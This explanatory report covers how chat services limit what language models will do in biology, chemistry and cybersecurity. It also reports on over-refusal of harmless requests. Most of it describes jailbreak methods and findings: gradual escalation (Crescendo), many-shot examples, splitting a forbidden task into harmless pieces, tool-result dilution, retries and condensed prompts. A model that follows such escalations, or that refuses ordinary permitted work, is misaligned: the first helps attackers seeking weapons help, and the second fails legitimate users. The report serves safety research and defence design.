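# Limiting what a conversation with a language model can accomplish in high-risk domains

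## What does it mean to limit what a conversation can accomplish?

A large language model is a program that writes text one small piece at a time, choosing each piece based on the text before it. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google offer these models as chat services, where a person can exchange messages with the model for as long as they like. Each user message and the model's reply make up a turn. The models contain a good deal of knowledge about viruses, poisons and computer break-ins, so developers train them to decline some requests, and they usually refuse outright requests for help with a weapon. Some people get the help anyway by rewording the request or approaching it gradually over many turns.

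A provider can train the model to refuse more reliably. It can also build the service with capability restrictions, which are limits intended to keep certain results out of reach however the user words a request. For example, it can leave out a tool or close off a subject. Where a provider can place these restrictions depends on the steps between a user's message and the reply.

### How a chat service assembles its context

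The model keeps nothing from one turn to the next. OpenAI's guide for developers describes each request for text as independent and "stateless", so software has to maintain a conversation by sending the earlier messages again with each new one. Suppose a user asks how long cooked rice keeps in a refrigerator, then types "and frozen?" after the model answers. The model receives the first question, its answer and the new message together, and the earlier text shows that the user is still asking about rice. At the twentieth turn, the model processes the previous nineteen turns along with the new message. Developers can avoid resending the messages themselves by pointing to the previous response, or by storing the conversation as an object that holds messages, tool calls and tool outputs and carries over between sessions and devices. The model still processes the earlier text again, and OpenAI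 bills for all the earlier input each time a developer chains a new response to the previous one.

The context window is the text a model can read at once. Anthropic's *Understanding the context window* compares it to a working memory, separate from the much larger body of text the model learned from in training. The model's own output counts towards the window's maximum size. When a conversation outgrows the window, a chat application can drop the oldest text first, without notice. Anthropic's interface for programmers instead returns an error on newer models, and the developer decides what to cut.

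The user doesn't type much of the text in the context window. The business running the service usually places a system prompt at the front, which the US standards institute NIST (2025) describes as instructions that set out the model's particular use. The service may add files that the user has uploaded. It may also offer tools, which are functions outside the model such as web search, code execution or email. The model writes a request to use a tool, ordinary software carries it out, and the result goes into the context as more text. With persistent memory, the service stores some information from one conversation and inserts it into later ones. In every case, software outside the model decides what goes into the context, so the provider can also keep material out.

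According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*, the automated safety checks on Claude Fable, a family of highly capable models, cover everything the model reads, including memory, files, web results and material from connected applications. A check can therefore block a request because of text the user did not type. If the user returns to Fable after the service has switched to a weaker model, the original request is still in the conversation and may set off the same check again. Editing the earlier message often helps.

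### Refusals, jailbreaks and hard limits

Refusal training teaches a model to decline harmful requests. In its simplest form, developers collect such requests, pair them with refusals, and adjust the model's weights (the numbers that determine its output) until it also refuses similar requests that weren't in the training data. Developers also collect people's ratings of replies, train a second model to predict those ratings, and use its predictions to train the first model. Both methods require the model to generalise from examples, so it can refuse an innocent question that resembles a harmful one, or answer a harmful question that is unlike any of the examples.

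A jailbreak is an input, or a series of inputs, that gets a model to give help its developers trained it to refuse. Some jailbreaks put the request inside a role-play, others disguise it with an encoding, and a multi-turn attack spreads it over several turns. They exploit the difficulty of knowing who is asking and why. Whether a request deserves an answer often depends on both, but in an ordinary chat the model's main evidence about them is text that the user wrote.

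Siddiqui, Triantafillou and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue for capability control because they consider alignment, the effort to make a model follow human intentions and values, "soft". The right answer varies with the context, and attackers have exploited this by presenting harmful requests as educational ones. Capability control sets hard limits. It covers any intervention that aims to prevent people from eliciting a given capability at all, whether in benign use or under attack. For example, they would disallow, in every context, detailed operational guidance on making human pathogens more lethal. The rule deliberately ignores the asker's reasons, so it blocks scientists with a legitimate purpose as well as attackers with a convincing story.

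Siddiqui and colleagues sort the available methods into three layers, following the life of a model from its raw material to the finished service.

The earliest point at which developers can limit a model is its training data. They can filter out dangerous material, build a collection that contains only what they want the model to learn, or generate synthetic text. Filtering works only if it removes nearly all the material that gives rise to a dangerous capability, and correcting a mistake found after training may mean retraining the model at great expense.

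Learning comes next, meaning changes to the model's weights or internal representations. It includes refusal training; "unlearning", which is meant to remove particular knowledge after the model has acquired it; and adversarial training, in which developers attack the model and train it to withstand the attacks. An adversarially trained model may still fail against an attack its developers did not try, and anyone who can retrain the weights can undo much of this training.

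The last layer is the deployed system, which consists of system prompts, classifiers that screen requests and replies, monitors that read the model's written reasoning, and rules about which information may lead to which action. Siddiqui and colleagues regard this layer as a primary defence for models that act through tools, because some of its methods can give a firm guarantee. For example, a service with no email tool cannot send an email, whatever the user writes. The layer does not protect models whose weights anyone can download, because the person running the model can remove these safeguards.

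How strictly a limit holds depends on more than the layer that imposes it. A system prompt that forbids a subject is part of the deployed system, yet users can often persuade the model to ignore it. Classifiers estimate whether a text falls in a forbidden category, and they are sometimes wrong. Even a prohibition written without exceptions can therefore depend on software recognising the forbidden content. Siddiqui and colleagues recommend using all three layers together because they expect each to fail somewhere.

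Suppressing a capability is different from removing it. A suppressed capability remains in the model, and a clever prompt or further training may bring it back. Refusal training mostly suppresses capabilities, as do classifiers, which act on inputs and outputs without changing the model. Filtering training data and unlearning might remove a capability, though supposedly unlearned knowledge has re-emerged in several studies. Tests cannot easily distinguish suppression from removal, because a model that fails to produce something may lack the ability, or the ability may only be suppressed. The distinction matters most when people can alter the model's weights. Users of a hosted service normally cannot, so dependable suppression might be enough there.

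Siddiqui and colleagues answer two objections. The first is that a fully aligned model would need no separate controls, because it would decline harmful requests by itself. They reply that a model that judges requests by their context can be manipulated through that context, and that a hard limit is a backstop for when its judgement fails. The second is that knowledge in a large model is too interconnected to cut out the dangerous part without damaging the rest. They concede much of this, but argue that making a capability harder to extract still stops most realistic attackers, who have limited resources. That argument is plausible for a lone amateur but weaker for a state weapons programme.

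The "alignment tax" is the time, computing power and performance that a developer gives up to make a model safe. Siddiqui and colleagues conjecture that capability control, rather than alignment proper, causes most of this loss, especially the loss of performance. They point to over-refusal, where a model turns down harmless requests, and attribute it to safety guardrails rather than to any inability to follow the user's intent. They ran no experiment to test the conjecture. Developers usually train for both goals at once, which makes the causes hard to separate. The answer also depends partly on definitions, because if every refusal counts as capability control, then so does any loss from wrongful refusals.

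Other research does not settle the question. *The Alignment Veto* (2025) tests 26 models on their knowledge of different cultures. Safety training made the models refuse more sensitive questions but did not lower their accuracy on the questions they answered. This is consistent with the idea that safety training reduces usefulness more through refusals than through worse answers, though the study does not identify which part of the training caused the refusals. The survey *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) notes that studies of the alignment tax measure several different things, and recommends measuring safety and usefulness together instead of assuming that improving one must reduce the other.

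### The domains, and a forbidden task in three pieces

Providers reserve their strictest limits for a few subjects. Biology is one because, according to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the model could give someone developing a biological weapon capabilities they could find nowhere else. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* groups chemistry with biology because advances in either can make it easier to build and use weapons. Offensive cybersecurity is another such subject. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the company could not rule out that its model Astra had reached a "Critical" level. A model meets that level if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human help.

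All three subjects are dual-use, meaning that the same knowledge can be used for legitimate or harmful purposes. Making a live vaccine requires growing the pathogen it protects against. Anthropic also cites captopril, a blood pressure drug that scientists developed after isolating the components of snake venom that make blood pressure crash. A request for help with one step of such work may look the same whether it comes from a legitimate researcher or someone who intends harm.

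Suppose a forbidden task requires three pieces of help, A, B and C. Students ask about A for their coursework, technicians need B in their daily work, and C is a common troubleshooting question. If someone requests the whole task, the model refuses. If someone asks for A, later for B and then for C, the model may answer all three, and the user may put the answers together. Splitting a forbidden task into acceptable requests like this is called decomposition. It works only if the user can combine the answers, which may be the hardest part in real laboratory work. Where that is so, the model most needs to guard against helping the user combine them.

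A service can limit six things, and each bears on the example differently.

| What the service limits | What changes in the A, B, C example |
|---|---|
| History | The model no longer sees its answers on A and B when the request for C arrives, though the user still has them |
| Topics | The service refuses C, or sends it to a weaker model, for everyone who asks |
| Tools | The model can explain C but cannot search for it, run it or send it anywhere |
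| Memory | A conversation next week starts without any record of A |
| Knowledge | The model never learned C, or has lost it, and cannot supply it from its own weights |
| Users | Only people whose identity or profession the provider has checked can obtain C |

Limits on knowledge apply at the training data and learning layers. The other five act on the deployed system, so a provider can change them without retraining the main model and can set them differently for different customers.

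### Measuring attacks and mistakes

The usual measure of a safeguard's strength is the attack success rate, the share of attempted attacks that obtain the forbidden result. If testers make 50 attempts and 4 succeed, the rate is 8%. A low rate can be less reassuring than it looks, because attackers may try again. If each attempt had an independent 8% chance of success, an attacker who made ten attempts would succeed at least once about 57% of the time.

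The figure also depends on what counts as success. Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026), in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, found no standard definition. Some studies count any reply that does not openly refuse, others require a serious attempt at an answer, and the strictest require a reply that fulfils the harmful purpose. A vague but cooperative reply meets the loosest standard but not the strictest, so success rates from different studies are often not comparable.

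In their benchmark for the industry consortium MLCommons, Maple and colleagues put the same harmful requests to eight openly downloadable models, first plainly and then rewritten as known single-message jailbreaks. The share of unsafe replies rose from 11.08% to 18.65%. For requests about indiscriminate weapons it rose from 3.65% to nearly 18%, so safe replies to plain requests were a poor predictor of safe replies to jailbreaks. Three of the larger models gave fewer unsafe replies to the jailbreaks than to the plain requests. That might reflect real robustness, but Maple and colleagues also raise the possibility that the models were reacting to a jailbreak's form rather than its content. The automated judges tended to label safe replies as unsafe.

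A safeguard can reach an attack success rate of zero by blocking everything. As Maple and colleagues put it, "a system that does nothing is vacuously safe." The attack success rate therefore needs to be read alongside the false positive rate, which is the share of legitimate requests that a safeguard blocks or diverts. Harmful requests are rare, so even a low false positive rate can mean that most of the requests a safeguard stops are legitimate. Suppose that 10 of 10,000 requests are harmful, and that the safeguard stops 9 of those and 2% of the rest. It then stops about 200 legitimate requests, which make up more than 95% of all the requests it stops.

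Anthropic accepted a drawback of this kind when it released Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked. Blocked questions went to a less capable model instead of being refused outright, an arrangement called fallback. In August 2026, the company changed which biology questions it blocked, and biology fallbacks fell by about 85% in its own tests. Professional work in fields such as virology and toxicology remained blocked.

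Neither rate fully describes the A, B, C task if testers score one reply at a time. In the MLCommons scheme, a neutral reply that gives only background or widely available information is not a violation. Three such replies would count as three safe results, even if together they gave the user everything needed for the forbidden task.

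## Why can a long conversation obtain what a single question cannot?

A model computes each reply from everything in its context window, so it may refuse a question at the start of a conversation but answer it at the tenth turn. Researchers have proposed several mechanisms for this. The user may escalate in steps too small to trigger a refusal, or fill the context with examples of an assistant complying. The model's internal signal for refusal may weaken. Later text may make the original request less prominent. A simpler possibility is that someone who sends ten messages has ten chances to succeed, and the conversation itself adds little.

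The answer affects which limits a provider should set. Limiting the history the model sees should help if earlier turns make it more compliant, but limiting the number of attempts should help more if attackers gain mainly from trying again.

### Gradual escalation

In *Great, Now Write an Article About That*, Microsoft researchers Russinovich, Salem and Eldan (2024) introduced an attack they named Crescendo. The attacker opens with a general and apparently harmless question, then asks for a little more in each message, referring back to what the model has just written, until it produces something it would have refused to write at the outset. The researchers reported high success rates on every system they tried, including ChatGPT, Gemini and Anthropic's chat service. They also found that an automated version outperformed other leading jailbreaks by 29–61% on GPT-4 and by 49–71% on Gemini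 Pro. Microsoft responded by updating the software behind its AI products, including its Copilot assistants.

A message in such an attack can be short and bland because the sensitive material is already in the conversation, in the model's own words. The follow-up "and frozen?" made sense only after the question about cooked rice, and a filter that reads only the newest message likewise has little context for judging it. *Crescendo* (Russinovich and Salem, 2025) describes the weakness as a gap between what a model can do and what it will do.

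Li, Wulianghai and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, tested whether the gradual order matters. They put a series of preliminary questions before a forbidden request, graded each question by how malicious it was, and changed only the series, keeping the number of turns fixed. On the open model Llama-3, the request succeeded 82% of the time after questions of rising malice, 48% after a random order, and 46% after mild questions throughout. The rising order did at least as well as the alternatives on all seven models, but sometimes only tied. On Vicuna-7b, an older model, the request succeeded 96% of the time after either rising or mild questions, and 24% after a random order.

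### Many examples in the context

In *Many-shot Jailbreaking* (2024), Anil, Durmus and colleagues showed that a long context can make a model vulnerable even without a real conversation. They invented up to several hundred exchanges in which an assistant answers harmful questions, added the real request at the end, and sent everything as one message. Claude 2.0 never complied after 5 examples but did so consistently after 256.

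The attack relies on in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up a task from examples in its prompt without any change to its weights. A model that reads several English sentences with their French translations will translate the next one. In the same way, a model that reads hundreds of compliant answers tends to comply again. Anil and colleagues found that the effect follows a power law:

average of −log P = C / n^α + K

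Here n is the number of examples, and P is the probability that the model gives a particular harmful reply after reading them. The average runs over many harmful requests. The quantity −log P is zero when the reply is certain and grows as the reply becomes less likely. C sets how unlikely the reply is when there are few examples, and the exponent α sets how quickly further examples raise the probability. K is the part of the average that remains however many examples the model reads.

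If, to use invented values, C is 8, α is 0.5 and K is zero for a given request, the probability of the harmful reply is about 0.03% with one example, 14% with 16 and 61% with 256. An attack that almost always fails in a short test can therefore work well in a long context, and a developer can use the formula to estimate how long that context has to be.

Safety training raised C but left α largely unchanged, even when the training targeted this attack specifically. In the invented example, doubling C to 16 cuts the probability at 256 examples from 61% to 37%, but an attacker can raise it back to 61% by using 1,024 examples. Training that brought α close to zero would make extra examples nearly useless. None of the methods the researchers tried achieved this, and it may be hard to do without weakening in-context learning on harmless tasks, which follows the same kind of curve. *Mitigating Many-Shot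 Jailbreaking* (2025) reproduced the power law on a newer open model, Llama 3.1 8B.

Other defences change the prompt. When Anil and colleagues put a written warning before and after a prompt with 205 examples, the success rate fell from 61% to 2%. Adding examples of refusals lowered it only to 54%. They did not determine what drawbacks the warning has for ordinary users. A provider could also shorten the context, but they considered this undesirable because it makes the model less useful.

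An attacker seeking dangerous biological knowledge would presumably lack the expertise to write hundreds of correct examples on that subject, but a varied mixture of examples that left out the target topic worked about as well as examples on the topic itself. Examples from a single unrelated topic failed.

Many-shot jailbreaking probably explains only part of how jailbreaks work in ordinary chats. The basic attack needs a programming interface, because services such as ChatGPT did not let users insert invented replies into the history. A real conversation of five or ten turns also contains far fewer examples than the attack needed on Claude 2.0. The model's earlier answers may still work as examples of compliance, but a jailbreak that succeeds within five turns must also depend on something else.

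### A weakening signal for refusal

A language model represents the text it reads as long lists of numbers. Earlier research had identified a direction in those numbers associated with refusal, and suppressing it stopped models from refusing. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *State-Dependent Safety Failures in Multi-Turn Language Model Interaction*, measured how strongly this direction appeared during an attack on Llama-3-8B. Its strength in the last layer was 2.35 for a plainly worded harmful request, compared with 0.13 after the first turn of the attack, 0.08 after the second and about zero after the third.

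In the researchers' figures, the refusal signal seems to drop suddenly, although they describe a steady movement away from refusal. About 94% of the drop came at the first turn, when the attack gave the model a professional role and softened the wording of the request. Later turns mostly kept the signal low. The researchers reach a similar reading, describing a rapid crossing followed by small steps. Much of the effect may therefore come from how the attacker frames the first message, which a limit on conversation history would not affect.

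With up to seven turns, the same attack obtained fully harmful replies from Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 74.0% of requests and from GPT-4o on 94.5%. The best single-message attack in the comparison reached 39.5% and 70.5%, respectively. These are older models, and the researchers could examine the internals of only the open model. They warn against using the refusal signal alone to detect attacks, because it is naturally low in harmless technical discussions and creative writing.

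Bullwinkel, Russinovich and colleagues (2025), in *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks*, tested a model trained with "circuit breakers", which are meant to interrupt the internal patterns that lead to harmful output. In earlier tests, unfamiliar single-message attacks had succeeded against such a model 3.8% of the time on average, while automated multi-turn Crescendo attacks succeeded 54.2% of the time in this study. The figures are not directly comparable because they come from different tests. The automated scorer also did not always agree with the researchers about what counted as success, so they confirmed five attacks by hand. Each Crescendo attack could take back a failed message and try another up to ten times, so the gap reflects repeated attempts as well as the conversation.

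### Dilution of the original request

Tool results can also push the user's request far back in the context, because a model may call several tools before it answers. Takehi, Hachiuma and colleagues (2026) studied this in *MLLMs Fail to Refuse when Using Tools Agentically*, using 11 models that accept images and text. They gave each model harmful requests paired with images from three collections, once without tools and once with tools for tasks such as zooming in or reading text.

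Access to tools raised the rate at which models failed to refuse, for every model on every collection. The average increase was 5.7 percentage points, or 17.7% in relative terms. The rate rose from 13.6% to 18.1% for Claude Opus 4.6 and from 14.6% to 16.8% for GPT-5.4. Each case involved one request from the user, so refusals can weaken within a single turn.

Takehi and colleagues suggest that the harmful request gets lost among the tool results, an effect they call context dilution. Among requests that a model had refused without tools, they found that failures rose with the number of tool calls. This is weak evidence by itself, because the models chose how many calls to make. A model that recognises a harmful request at once has no reason to call a tool, so the cases with no calls would contain few failures even without context dilution.

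The second test is more convincing because the researchers changed what the model saw. Just before the final answer, they showed it the original request and image again. Refusal failures fell in every model, by 7.6% on average. A service could do the same with little extra work, since the software that assembles the context already has the request.

When the researchers replaced the zoom tool with a fake one that returned the original image unchanged, the failure rate was almost the same as with the real tool (34.2% and 34.0%). This complicates the explanation, because what the tool returned mattered little. The researchers propose that tool use also shifts the model towards describing what it has observed. Even among successful refusals, 52.3% of replies with tools began by describing the image, while replies without tools usually began with the refusal or a safety concern.

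### Cisco's tests of closed models

Most of the experiments on mechanisms used open or older models, but *Proprietary Problems* (Conley and Chang, 2026), a study for the networking company Cisco, tested 15 closed models in May. Each model received 2,006 single-message attacks, and together the models received 6,986 multi-turn attacks in which the attacker could adapt to the replies. Success rates ranged from 2.19% to 64.91% for single messages and from 7.89% to 88.30% over several turns.

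| Model | Single-message attacks that succeeded | Multi-turn attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.19% | 11.16% |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.74% | 24.68% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.10% | 73.35% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning off | 34.15% | 88.30% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning on | 23.98% | 43.47% |
| Amazon Nova Lite | 63.61% | 28.87% |
| Amazon Nova 2 Lite | 34.05% | 7.89% |

A low failure rate on single messages did not guarantee a low rate over several turns. GPT-5.4 was nine times as likely to fail in the multi-turn tests as in the single-message tests, though the Amazon models failed much less often in conversations. The testers halved Grok's multi-turn failure rate by switching on its reasoning mode, in which the model works through a problem before replying.

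The rows do not isolate the effect of adding turns, because Conley and Chang did not ask the same questions in both formats. They present the work as a comparison of models rather than a test of causes. The single messages already included disguises such as impersonation and paraphrase, chosen partly because they had worked before, which may help explain why the Amazon models did worse on them. The rates are per attack, and conversations contained 4.8 attacks on average, so the chance that a conversation yields at least one success could be higher. The testers used the models without the system prompts and content filters that a finished product might add.

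In July, Cisco's researchers reported getting past the biological-weapons safeguards of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini within five turns by gradually steering the conversation around the models' restrictions, according to *No AI model is fully resistant to bioweapon queries, Cisco found* (Constantin, 2026). The article's headline gives a success rate of 88%, but that figure may not be specific to biology, because it matches the highest rate in the May tests, which covered many subjects. Obtaining information about biological weapons is also a looser standard than obtaining help that would let someone make one. Still, the result shows that escalation continues to work on leading services in one of the subjects their providers guard most closely.

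### History or repeated attempts?

The cleanest way to isolate the effect of earlier messages is to compare a model's response to the full conversation with its response to the final message alone. Kumarappan and Mujoo (2025) made this comparison in *Automating Deception*, using seven models and 1,500 five-message scenarios. The conversations began with innocuous questions and ended with a harmful request under a pretext such as professional research.

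On requests about illegal activities, conversation history raised the attack success rate from 0.7% to 33.5% against GPT-4o Mini, from 27.4% to 59.4% against GPT-4o, and from 28.9% to 43.9% against GPT-5. The effect was inconsistent for offensive content. History lowered the rate from 78.8% to 68.2% against GPT-5 Mini and from 73.8% to 66.0% against GPT-4o. Attacks on Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude 3 Haiku succeeded in fewer than 2% of cases with or without history. Earlier turns can evidently make a model more likely to comply, but they can also make it more likely to refuse. In preliminary tests, Kumarappan and Mujoo found that more frequent mentions of the sensitive topic led to more refusals.

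They recommend that a safety system judge the last request again without the earlier conversation. This would have caught many of their own attacks, whose final messages spelled out the harmful request. It would do little against a Crescendo attack that ends with a vague reference to the model's previous answer.

Li, Zhang and colleagues altered the history in other ways while keeping the final question fixed. Shuffling the earlier turns, cutting some of them or inserting a refusal all made the model less compliant. A refusal had the strongest effect when it came late or replaced the opening. These results support the view that the model's compliance depends partly on the earlier turns.

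Direct evidence also suggests that persistence alone does not explain the results. Li, Wulianghai and colleagues compared a direct request, the same request repeated with small changes after each refusal, and a conversation that escalated gradually. On GPT-4o, the direct request succeeded 12% of the time, repetition 18% and escalation 71%. On Llama-3.3-70B, the rates were 5%, 9% and 44%. The conversations with repeated requests were about as long as those that escalated, so neither length nor persistence explains most of the difference. *MultiBreak* (2026) also allowed only one attempt per attack and found that success still rose with the number of turns.

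The evidence that retries matter is strongest for attacks that search through many possible conversations. *MT-JailBench* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tested five multi-turn methods on four models. Its generous setting allowed up to 50 exchanges with the model, while its restricted setting allowed 10, with at most three retries per turn and no fresh starts. Three of the methods had success rates 12 to 36 percentage points lower in the restricted setting. ActorBreaker, which switches between different storylines, fell from 64.8% to 30.8% on GPT-4o. Crescendo's success rate hardly changed, with differences from −3.2 to +5.0 points depending on the model. But the restricted setting still allowed some retries, so the results don't show how Crescendo would do with none.

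Zhang and colleagues also found that the choice of judge could matter more than the number of attempts. Foot-in-the-Door, an escalation method, succeeded 86.8% of the time on GPT-4o according to its own judge, but only 17.6% of the time when three judges had to agree. The escalation that was compared with repeated requests was of this type, so its 71% success rate may be a poor measure of how often an attacker would get something useful. However, a lenient judge would not by itself explain why repetition did so much worse.

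Repeated attempts can be effective without any conversation. *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (2024) tests attacks that send many variations of one request and count as successful if any of them works. The paper fits the results with a formula of almost the same form as the many-shot law, −log(success rate) = a / N^b, where N is the number of attempts and a and b are constants fitted to each model. So the success rate can rise along a similar curve whether an attacker adds examples to the context or tries again. A chart showing that longer attacks succeed more often is therefore not enough for a provider to decide whether to limit context length or the number of attempts.

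The exchange of messages may not be essential either. *M2S* (2025) condensed multi-turn jailbreaks into single prompts and found that these could work as well as the originals or better. An attacker may still need a conversation to discover what works, but can then paste a condensed version into a new chat, which a cap on the number of turns would not prevent.

Li, Zhang and colleagues removed parts of their attack on Llama-3-8B one at a time, which allows a comparison of history and retries but does not fully separate their effects. Removing the history lowered the success rate by 25.5%, and removing the retries lowered it by 19.7%. The complete attack succeeded on 94% of the requests, so roughly 70% still succeeded without any history, through the softened wording, the assigned role and the retries.

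This evidence suggests that conversation history contributes to many multi-turn jailbreaks and that retries contribute heavily to some. Limiting either should stop some attacks, though how many will depend on the model and the method. Shortening the history has drawbacks, and attackers can easily evade a limit on retries by starting a new conversation if the service does not link it to the first.

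The two limits also overlap, because a retry changes the history. In Li, Zhang and colleagues' experiment, the attack retried a failed exchange before adding it to the history. Without retries, refusals stayed in the history and made further refusals more likely. A chat service that lets users edit or delete a refused message may give an attacker the same advantage. But legitimate users also edit messages to recover when a harmless request sets off a safety check. A service could keep the feature and count refusals in a separate record that users cannot erase.

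## Would shorter conversations and less memory help?

If earlier turns can make a model more compliant, a provider could end each conversation after a few turns and start the next with an empty context. Microsoft tried this in February 2023 with Bing Chat, the chatbot it had just added to its search engine.

### Bing Chat's turn cap

Bing Chat had no turn limit when Microsoft opened it to preview users. After the first week, Microsoft's *The new Bing & Edge* reported that the chatbot could become repetitive in sessions of 15 or more questions, and that users could provoke it into replies that were unhelpful or in the wrong tone. Microsoft suspected that the model lost track of which question it was answering and sometimes copied the tone of the user's messages.

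In another post under the same title, Microsoft capped chats at 5 turns per session and 50 per day. After the fifth turn, the service prompted the user to start a new topic with a cleared context. Microsoft wrote that the vast majority of users found their answers within 5 turns, and that only about 1% of conversations had 50 or more messages. The 1% figure is little help in judging how much the cap affected users, because a conversation reaches 5 turns long before 50 messages. The share of conversations that went past the fifth turn would have been more useful, but Microsoft did not give it.

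Microsoft began relaxing the cap within a week. It said that it had acted on "a handful of cases" and that many users wanted longer chats back, partly so they could search more effectively. It also added a counter below each reply showing how close users were to the limit. The cap rose again in March (Windows Central, *Bing Chat limits have been raised to 10 chats per session*) and in June (Okemwa, 2023, *Bing Chat increases turn limit to 30*).

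| Date in 2023 | Turns per session | Turns per day |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-February | 5 | 50 |
| Five days later | 6 | 60 |
| March | 10 | 120 |
| June | 30 | 300 |

Microsoft capped sessions at 5 turns to stop erratic replies. The cap does prevent 15-turn sessions, but when Microsoft announced it and when it first relaxed it, the company gave no figures on how often erratic replies occurred before or after the change.

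The cap would have been a weak defence against someone seeking dangerous help. Cisco's five-turn jailbreaks would have fitted within a single session. Bing's users could open ten full sessions a day under the original cap, and still could in June. In the A, B, C example, a user could ask for each piece in a separate session. Clearing the context stops a vague follow-up from working if it depends on the model's previous answer, but the user can paste that answer into the new session.

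### How long does a harmful prompt need to be?

A theoretical result seems more favourable to length limits. *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wolf, Avnery and colleagues, 2023) proves that, under certain assumptions, for any behaviour a model has even a small tendency to show, some prompt can bring it out. The rarer the behaviour, the longer the prompt must be for the proof to guarantee this.

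They treat the model as a mixture of two sources of text:

P = α P₋ + (1 − α) P₊

P is the probability the model gives to a piece of text. P₋ is the ill-behaved source, P₊ is the well-behaved one, and α is the weight of the ill-behaved source before the model has read anything. The formula describes how a model's predictions change with context, though no real model contains two separate parts like this. If the prompt contains text that the ill-behaved source would be much more likely to produce than the well-behaved one, the weight shifts towards the ill-behaved source, and the model's next sentence becomes more like what that source would produce.

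The proof needs three assumptions:

- Every sentence has a behaviour score between −1 (very bad) and +1 (very good), and the ill-behaved source has an average score of γ or lower after any prompt, where γ is a negative number.
- The two sources remain distinguishable. Each new sentence from the ill-behaved source favours that source over the other by more than β on average, measured as the logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities.
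- The weight α is greater than zero.

A prompt then exists that pushes the average score of the model's next sentence below γ + ε, where ε is any small margin. Its length in sentences is:

(1/β) × (log(1/α) + log(1/ε) + log 4)

The logarithms are natural. Wolf and colleagues estimated from experiments on Meta's Llama models that log(1/α) lies between 18 and 30 and β between 5 and 20. If log(1/α) is 20, the ill-behaved source starts with a weight of about one in 485 million. With β at 10 and ε at 0.1, the formula then gives (20 + 2.3 + 1.4) / 10, or about 2.4, so three sentences are enough.

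Three sentences can overcome such long odds because each multiplies the odds in favour of the ill-behaved source by about e¹⁰, or 22,000. Two sentences make the odds roughly even, and the third makes them about 22,000 to 1.

If further safety training made the ill-behaved source a thousand times rarer, the result would rise from 2.4 sentences to 3.1. With ε kept at 0.1, the formula gives about one to seven sentences across the full range of estimates from the Llama experiments. For it to reach 100 sentences with β at 10, α would have to be around 1 in 10⁴³³.

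Wolf and colleagues suggest that limits on prompt length "may serve as guardrails in theory", because the length at which their theorem guarantees a successful prompt is greater for a better-aligned model. The theorem gives little practical support for this. A user can type seven sentences in one message, so a cap on turns would not keep prompts below that length. The formula also gives only an upper bound on the length needed, so shorter prompts may work too. To show that a cap is safe, someone would have to prove that no prompt below it succeeds.

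The theorem doesn't show that attacks are easy in practice either. The prompt in its proof consists of sentences drawn from the ill-behaved source, which nobody can extract from a real model. The researchers approximated that source by training a copy of Llama 2 13B to display a behaviour, then gave sentences from the copy to the original chat model. The original began to behave badly after about three sentences, close to the prediction. Adding an instruction to behave well delayed this by about one sentence.

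But the behaviours in these experiments were attitudes, such as hostility to immigration, and the theorem concerns only the model's next sentence. Useful help with a dangerous biological procedure requires many correct sentences and knowledge that the model may lack. If a developer removed a behaviour completely, α would be zero and the theorem would no longer apply.

Wolf and colleagues also extended the theorem to conversations, where the user must supply more text for the guarantee to hold. A well-aligned model tends to refuse at first, and its refusals stay in the context as further evidence for the well-behaved source. In their formula, the extra text needed is a multiple of the length of the model's replies. They estimate this multiple at roughly two to three for the Llama models, ignoring some smaller terms. Li, Zhang and colleagues' experiments with inserted refusals are consistent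 with this result.

A Crescendo attack avoids this resistance because the model's early replies are cooperative. Clearing the context would erase those replies, but it would also erase any earlier refusal and let the attacker start over.

Developers may be able to prepare a model for long attacks without shortening its context. *Short-length Adversarial Training Helps LLMs Defend Long-length Jailbreak Attacks* (2025) examines attacks that add a string of text, called a suffix, to a harmful request. Its theory predicts that a model can withstand suffixes of length M after training only on suffixes of length proportional to √M. A suffix four times as long would require training suffixes only twice as long. The proof covers a simplified model on a statistical task, but tests on open language models showed the expected pattern. Neither the proof nor the tests cover conversations that escalate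 gradually, and in the many-shot experiments, safety training did little to reduce the benefit attackers got from adding more examples.

### Companion and mental-health chat

The case for limiting length is stronger in companion chat, where people treat a chatbot as a friend or partner, and in conversations about mental health than it is for dangerous procedures, which someone may be able to get in a few good answers. In companion chat, hours of conversation may themselves cause harm if the user withdraws from other people or becomes more distressed as the conversation goes on.

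OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) acknowledged that ChatGPT's safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges and that parts of the model's safety training may degrade as a conversation grows. For example, the model might correctly suggest a crisis line when a user first mentions suicide, but after many messages give an answer that its safeguards should have prevented. ChatGPT already encouraged users to take a break during very long sessions. OpenAI promised to make the safeguards more reliable in long conversations, but did not announce a cap on conversation length.

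Two months later, OpenAI estimated in *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) that its latest models were more than 95% reliable in long conversations. It built the test from realistic scenarios that were especially likely to cause failures, so the error rate in ordinary use should be lower. This is the best available evidence that a provider can reduce the problem through training, though OpenAI designed the test and defined what counted as a good reply. OpenAI also estimated that about 0.15% of weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. ChatGPT has so many users that even a low failure rate in those conversations could affect many people.

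Character.AI, a service where users talk to invented characters, chose a much stricter limit. In October 2025, it announced that it would end open-ended chat for users under 18 by November 25, as Fortune (2025) reported. Until then, it limited them to two hours a day and planned to lower that limit as the date approached. The company said it would check users' ages and was building other features for teenagers, such as tools for making videos and stories with the characters. Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety, also lists the restriction as applying from November 25.

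The announcement followed lawsuits by families of teenagers who had died by suicide or suffered mental health crises after becoming attached to chatbots, according to Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Age Limit Sparks Doubt It Will Solve Chatbot Issues*. Character.AI's chief executive, Karandeep Anand, instead cited unanswered questions about the long-term effects on teenagers, Mashable reported. He also mentioned OpenAI's admission that long conversations can become unpredictable.

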